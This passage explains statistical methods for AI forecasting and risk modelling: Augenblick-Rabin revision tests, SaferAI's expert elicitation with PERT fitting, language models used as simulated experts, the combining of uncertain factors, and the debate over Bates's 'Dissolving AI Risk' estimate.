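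The test is useful with many series of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people who revised a lot on one question tended to revise a lot on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) later found, in experiments and market data, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise their timelines too much after each new benchmark score and too little when the pace of progress really changes.

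Most published timelines cannot be tested this way because they give a date that moves instead of the probability of a fixed event. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational forecaster if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. An analyst therefore also needs the forecaster's variance, because the expected squared revision of the mean equals the expected fall in the variance. Someone whose distribution has a standard deviation of 30 years can reasonably move their mean by 13 years. If their variance fell by exactly the square of that revision, 169, it would go from 900 to 731, leaving a standard deviation of 27 years. Someone with a standard deviation of 5 years has a variance of only 25, so they should rarely move their mean that far. If they do so several times, their distribution was probably too narrow.

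That lets analysts look for overprecision decades before the outcome. They would need each forecaster's full distribution at every update, for a milestone whose definition stays the same, and preferably many forecasters who do not all react to the same news.

### Broad or narrow timelines?

Some people argue that nearly everyone should have broad AI timelines, for example a median of 2038 with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. They point out that well-informed people from different fields give very different dates. A forecaster with a narrow range must believe that most of these people are wrong, even though the forecaster's own side is often the mistaken one in such disputes.

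Many people with early medians also have broad distributions. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. A listener who heard only "four years" would probably have imagined three to five. These distributions have an early peak and a long tail rather than being flat over years, which would raise the problem of scale again.

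The case for narrower timelines is that evidence has accumulated, so old disagreement should count for less. The survey answers date from 2023, and the panel's answers predate METR's estimate. If two experts disagree and only one has seen the latest data, the other's forecast is little help in interpreting that data. Forecast errors have also mostly been in the same direction. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred over the 18 months to October 2026.

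That record supports earlier forecasts more than it supports narrower ones. A group whose model gave a probability under 4% to what the group observed three months later has learned that AI is moving faster than it thought, but also that its model can be badly wrong. The methods that now point to 2027 or 2028 share data and authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The November forecast is also wider than its headline suggests, because a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 leaves a 35–65% chance that it comes later, possibly much later.

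The interval score also penalizes wide intervals. An 80% interval from 1 to 5 years scores better than one from 3 to 100 years unless the AI takes more than about 14 years to arrive. A forecaster whose median is 12 years away gives nearly even odds to a wait that long, so the wide interval is the right one for them to report. Someone with good reason to think such a wait is very unlikely should not report the wide interval just to seem modest.

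The difference matters when planning a project that takes five years to produce results and is worthless if transformative AI comes first. With a 20% chance of that, the project keeps 80% of its expected value and may still be the best choice. If the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 is 35–65%, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters think, the project would lose at least that share of its value, since the AI could also arrive in the project's later years.

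## Three-point estimates in models of AI risk

A forecast of what AI will be able to do is not yet a forecast of the harm it will cause. To estimate harm, analysts often multiply several quantities together. Where data are missing, they ask experts for each quantity and an interval around it. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, did this for cyberattacks in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the yearly damage from one kind of attack as

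$$\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{damage per success}$$

They built nine models of this form and asked a panel of human experts about only one, the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. They advise against basing decisions on the exact results.

### Nine experts and up to fifty estimates

The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware model has ten quantities, because it splits the chance of success into several steps. Experts estimated each quantity at five levels of AI ability, so each gave up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds. A task from a hacking benchmark defined each level. Experts imagined criminals with full access to an AI that reliably solves that task and every easier one, but usually fails at harder ones. To save time, the organisers left out probabilities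 that were already at least 85% without AI.

Experts used the four-step procedure for each estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact wording. The last question is how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the interval "could capture the true value". The word "could" is unfortunate, because a range could contain the true value even if it probably doesn't. An expert who takes the question literally will give too high a figure, and the analyst will then make the distribution too narrow.

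Between rounds, superforecasters led an online discussion of the first answers. The experts then revised their estimates but did not have to agree. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value a third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same estimate for all five levels.

The intervals describe an expert's uncertainty about an average. If an expert is sure that successful attacks cost $500,000 on average, the interval should be narrow even if the cost of individual attacks ranges from $0 to $10 million.

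### PERT with movable ends

For probabilities, Murray and colleagues fitted a beta distribution from 0 to 1. The distribution can be flat, which lets experts express that they know nothing about a probability. A range of 10% to 90% held with 80% confidence fits a flat distribution exactly. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they used the PERT distribution but did not treat the expert's low and high values as its ends. A program keeps the peak at the best guess and moves both ends until the probability between the low and high values matches the expert's stated confidence.

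Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 50 and bounds of 40 and 60. The usual PERT shorthand treats the bounds as extremes and gives a standard deviation of 3.3, whatever the expert's confidence. With movable ends, the result depends on it:

| Confidence that the value is between 40 and 60 | Fitted range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 to 60 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 36 to 64 | 5.3 |
| 80% | 30 to 70 | 7.5 |
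| 50% | 14 to 86 | 13.4 |

(The first row is the ordinary PERT distribution, with its exact standard deviation instead of the shorthand.)

This answers much of Hahn's objection, because two experts who name the same three numbers can now get different distributions. But it does not distinguish between the two turbine engineers who answered 2, 4 and 12 weeks. Both are certain of that range, so they would state 100% confidence and get the same PERT distribution as before. The fourth question covers doubt about the range, whereas Hahn's certainty weight covers doubt about where in the range the value lies. An analyst who wants to allow for both kinds of doubt needs to ask for both numbers, or for several quantiles instead.

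### Thin tails and an invented maximum

Suppose a third engineer also answers 2, 4 and 12 weeks but is only 80% sure of the range. If the other 20% is split evenly between the two sides, the fitted distribution runs from about 0.3 to 23 weeks. Its mean is 6.6 weeks and its standard deviation is 3.8, compared with 5.0 and 1.7 if 2 and 12 were the extremes. The change is sensible, but the engineer never mentioned 23 weeks. That maximum comes from fitting a PERT curve that peaks at 4 weeks, with 10% of its area below 2 and 10% above 12.

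The program also sets the curve's shape near that end. The fitted curve gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that the repair takes more than 20 weeks. A lognormal curve with the same 80% interval gives 2.2%, nearly fifty times as much. The engineer's four answers give no reason to prefer either curve, so the analyst would have to ask directly how likely the repair is to take more than 20 weeks.

The program cannot fit some combinations of answers because it does not allow values below zero. If the engineer is only 50% sure of the range of 2 to 12 weeks, a quarter of the probability should lie below 2 weeks and a quarter above 12. A PERT distribution that starts at zero, peaks at 4 weeks and has a quarter of its probability above 12 ends at about 35 weeks and puts only 10% below 2, rather than a quarter.

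Murray and colleagues acknowledge the problem with tails. They expect damage per attack to include rare catastrophes that contribute much of the average, and doubt that experts can intuitively account for these when estimating a mean. They suggest modelling the tails separately. They also note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds some amount. This probability depends on the tail even more than the mean does.

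### Comparing the experts with one another

Nobody knows the true values in this study, so hit rates can't be calculated. Murray and colleagues instead tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group mean. They reasoned that an expert who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues ought to be less sure. The rank correlation between width and distance, calculated separately for each expert, averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

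This does not measure calibration. If an expert made every range ten times narrower, the correlation would not change, although the ranges would contain the truth far less often. Murray and colleagues point out that the whole group could also be wrong. Even the best expert may get a low score for disagreeing with the others confidently and with good reason. Differences in units could also inflate the scores. Ransoms run to hundreds of thousands of dollars and probabilities to less than 1, so an expert's ransom answers will have both the widest ranges and the largest distances unless the analyst puts everything on a common scale.

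Murray and colleagues describe how SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates. SaferAI changed three of twelve probabilities, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned a cybersecurity expert that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three. In one case, SaferAI had changed an estimate of 50%, with a range of 20% to 90%, to 85%, with a range of 60% to 95%. The expert suggested 60%, with a range of 40% to 80%. This best guess was closer to the original than to the false version, but its range was little more than half as wide as the original. The warning weakens the result, since a reviewer who expects errors is more likely to object to a number.

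### Language models as estimators

A full panel takes weeks or months, so Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They compared its estimates with the human experts' on the ransomware risk model and used its estimates alone for the other eight risk models. In its published prompts, SaferAI tells the language model that it has been overconfident in the past, then asks for a minimum, a maximum, a best estimate and its confidence in the range.

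The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of how much AI increases total damage was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and were less consistent in how they applied uncertainty. The human distributions, but not the model's, developed longer tails as the imagined AI became more capable, as one would expect when people have less experience to draw on.

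The model's narrow ranges also distorted the averages. In two of the nine scenarios, expected damage appeared to fall when attackers used the AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's prediction that such tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. Changing only the range can lower the mean. In the turbine example, with a best guess of 4 weeks and 80% confidence, a range of 2 to 12 weeks gives a mean repair time of 6.6 weeks, while a range of 3 to 5 weeks gives a mean of 4 weeks, about 40% lower.

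In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the ransomware study with two other models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Again, the models' estimates of probabilities were close to the human estimates, but their estimates of quantities were not. The table gives the median answers for the most capable AI in the study.

| Quantity | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Human experts | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
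| Number of attackers | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives an estimated number of attacks that is about 13 times the human estimate for Opus 4.1 and about 30% below it for GPT-5.1. Language models therefore do not estimate cautiously in general, and an analyst who relies on one model may get a result that another would contradict.

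One disagreement between the human and simulated experts came from the wording of the question. The experts' worksheet listed the share of victims who pay (30%) and the amount they pay ($550,000), then asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts gave the amount for victims who pay, about $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, which is arguably what the question asked for. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000. Because $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000, the same misunderstanding may explain the largest gap in SaferAI's own comparison, though that comparison used a different model.

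Discussion made this error worse. In the first round, only one simulated expert on Opus 4.1 interpreted the question as the humans did, and it estimated $575,000. After a summary showed that the other estimates were much lower, it called itself an outlier and lowered its estimate to $275,000.

Simulated experts are also less diverse than one would expect from their number. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after discussion. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after discussion. Analysts who use language models should therefore use several and keep the first-round answers, since the discussion itself produces some of the later agreement.

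Agreement with humans is a modest standard. In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels of human experts estimated the chance that criminals could develop malware with AI's help, and their averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one panel, but this doesn't show that the panel was right.

### How often the models' ranges contain the truth

Lorenz and Fritz also used questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed a language model the scores of other agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden score and give a plausible range. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and within each band of estimates, the average estimate was close to the average actual score. Lorenz and Fritz call these estimates well calibrated.

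The ranges did much worse, containing the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The ranges had no stated confidence level to compare these figures with, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals. Best estimates can be calibrated when ranges are not, because errors above and below the truth can cancel within a band even if every range is too narrow to include the true value.

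In earlier tests that set a confidence level of 90% or more, language models' intervals contained the truth far less often than that. None of these tests used the kind of question that comes up in risk modeling, and newer language models may do better. But nobody has good evidence that a language model's interval for the number of ransomware attackers would contain the truth as often as its stated confidence implies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, lists the calibration of simulated experts against real outcomes as a key unresolved problem. As a partial remedy, it suggests comparing single steps of a risk model with trials that measure how much an AI helps recruited participants.

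### Multiplying uncertain factors

When independent quantities are multiplied, their uncertainties combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle on a logarithmic scale. If each factor i follows a lognormal distribution and its 90% interval runs from the median divided by $k_i$ to the median times $k_i$, the interval for the product has

$$\ln k=\sqrt{(\ln k_1)^2+(\ln k_2)^2+\cdots}$$

Suppose a model has four factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3 either way. The product is then uncertain by a factor of 9. Multiplying the four lower ends together and the four upper ends together would give a factor of 81, which is too wide because independent factors are unlikely to be all low or all high at once. But if they tend to rise and fall together, the wider figure is closer to the truth:

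| Correlation between the factors (on the log scale) | 90% interval for the product, relative to its median | Mean, relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/9 to 9 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1/32 to 32 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 1/81 to 81 | 35 |

The last column matters most for expected harm. A long upper tail pulls the mean above the median, and both correlation and wider intervals lengthen the tail. Even with independent factors, the mean is at about the 75th percentile. In the SaferAI study, the humans' expected total damage was above the 75th percentile of their own distribution.

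Overprecision has the same effect as ignoring correlation. If each factor's uncertainty was really ninefold instead of threefold, the four independent factors would give the figures in the table's last row. Even if every median is right, intervals that are too narrow make the forecast look too certain and the estimate of expected harm too low.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence and rarely justify it. But an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so the chances of success at different steps should rise together. Estimating all such links is laborious, because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten quantities form 45.

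SaferAI's method keeps some of these links. Its simulation picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies them, and repeats. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks at $100,000 each and another expects 100 at $1 million each. Their totals are $1 million and $100 million, which average $50.5 million. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, it would also combine one expert's count with the other's cost, and the average would be only about $30 million.

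However, the method treats an expert's errors on different factors as independent. An expert who underestimates AI in general will give estimates that are too low for several factors, but the program draws each factor separately. Murray and colleagues say they also did not model another dependence, that more criminals may try an attack if it succeeds more often.

### The "Dissolving AI Risk" argument

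Products of probabilities also raise the question of how to summarise the result in one number. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. They estimated the chance of each of six steps that would together lead to a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, assuming that human-level AI is invented. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, and direct estimates of the whole probability averaged 23.2%. Yet Bates concluded that the best estimate is 1.6%, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

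Bates treated each step's probability as uncertain, drew many combinations of probabilities from the survey answers, and multiplied the probabilities in each combination. A single low probability makes the product low. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, although the average is 25%.

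Critics accepted that arithmetic but objected to Bates's use of the geometric mean of the odds to summarize the products. In the two-step example, this method gives 12.5%, but the catastrophe happens 25% of the time, so someone who bets on it at that price will profit on average. As with the unknown coin, the fair price for a single yes-or-no bet depends only on the ordinary average. Critics put that average at 9.65% for Bates's full distribution, six times the headline figure.

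The disagreement is partly about what the 42 answers represent. If they are opinions about one probability from people who have looked at the same evidence, pooling them with a geometric mean of odds is reasonable. But the talk of low-risk and high-risk worlds implies that they represent different ways the world might be, and in that case the ordinary average is right.

The low result also depends on drawing each step's probability independently. If the two probabilities are always high together or low together, the only possible products in the example are 1% and 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. A person who gives a high probability for one step may well do so for the others, and combining different people's answers removes that correlation.

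Some critics objected more broadly that a chain in which every step must happen favours low risk estimates. Suppose the two probabilities belonged to separate routes to catastrophe, either of which would be enough. The four equally likely risks would then be 19%, 91%, 91% and 99%, and one could conclude from the same answers that the world is probably high-risk. Bates acknowledges that the essay's conclusion holds only under particular assumptions about structure, and says that the essay deals only with uncertainty about the numbers.

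Bates's main recommendation holds despite the dispute over averages. If the risk is either 1% or 81%, finding out which is very valuable, because each calls for a different response. A planner who knows only the 41% average would not see this. But the spread is useful only if research can reveal which case is real, and a survey cannot show whether it can. A wide spread may also reflect things people can still change, such as who develops the AI, in which case money may be better spent on changing them.
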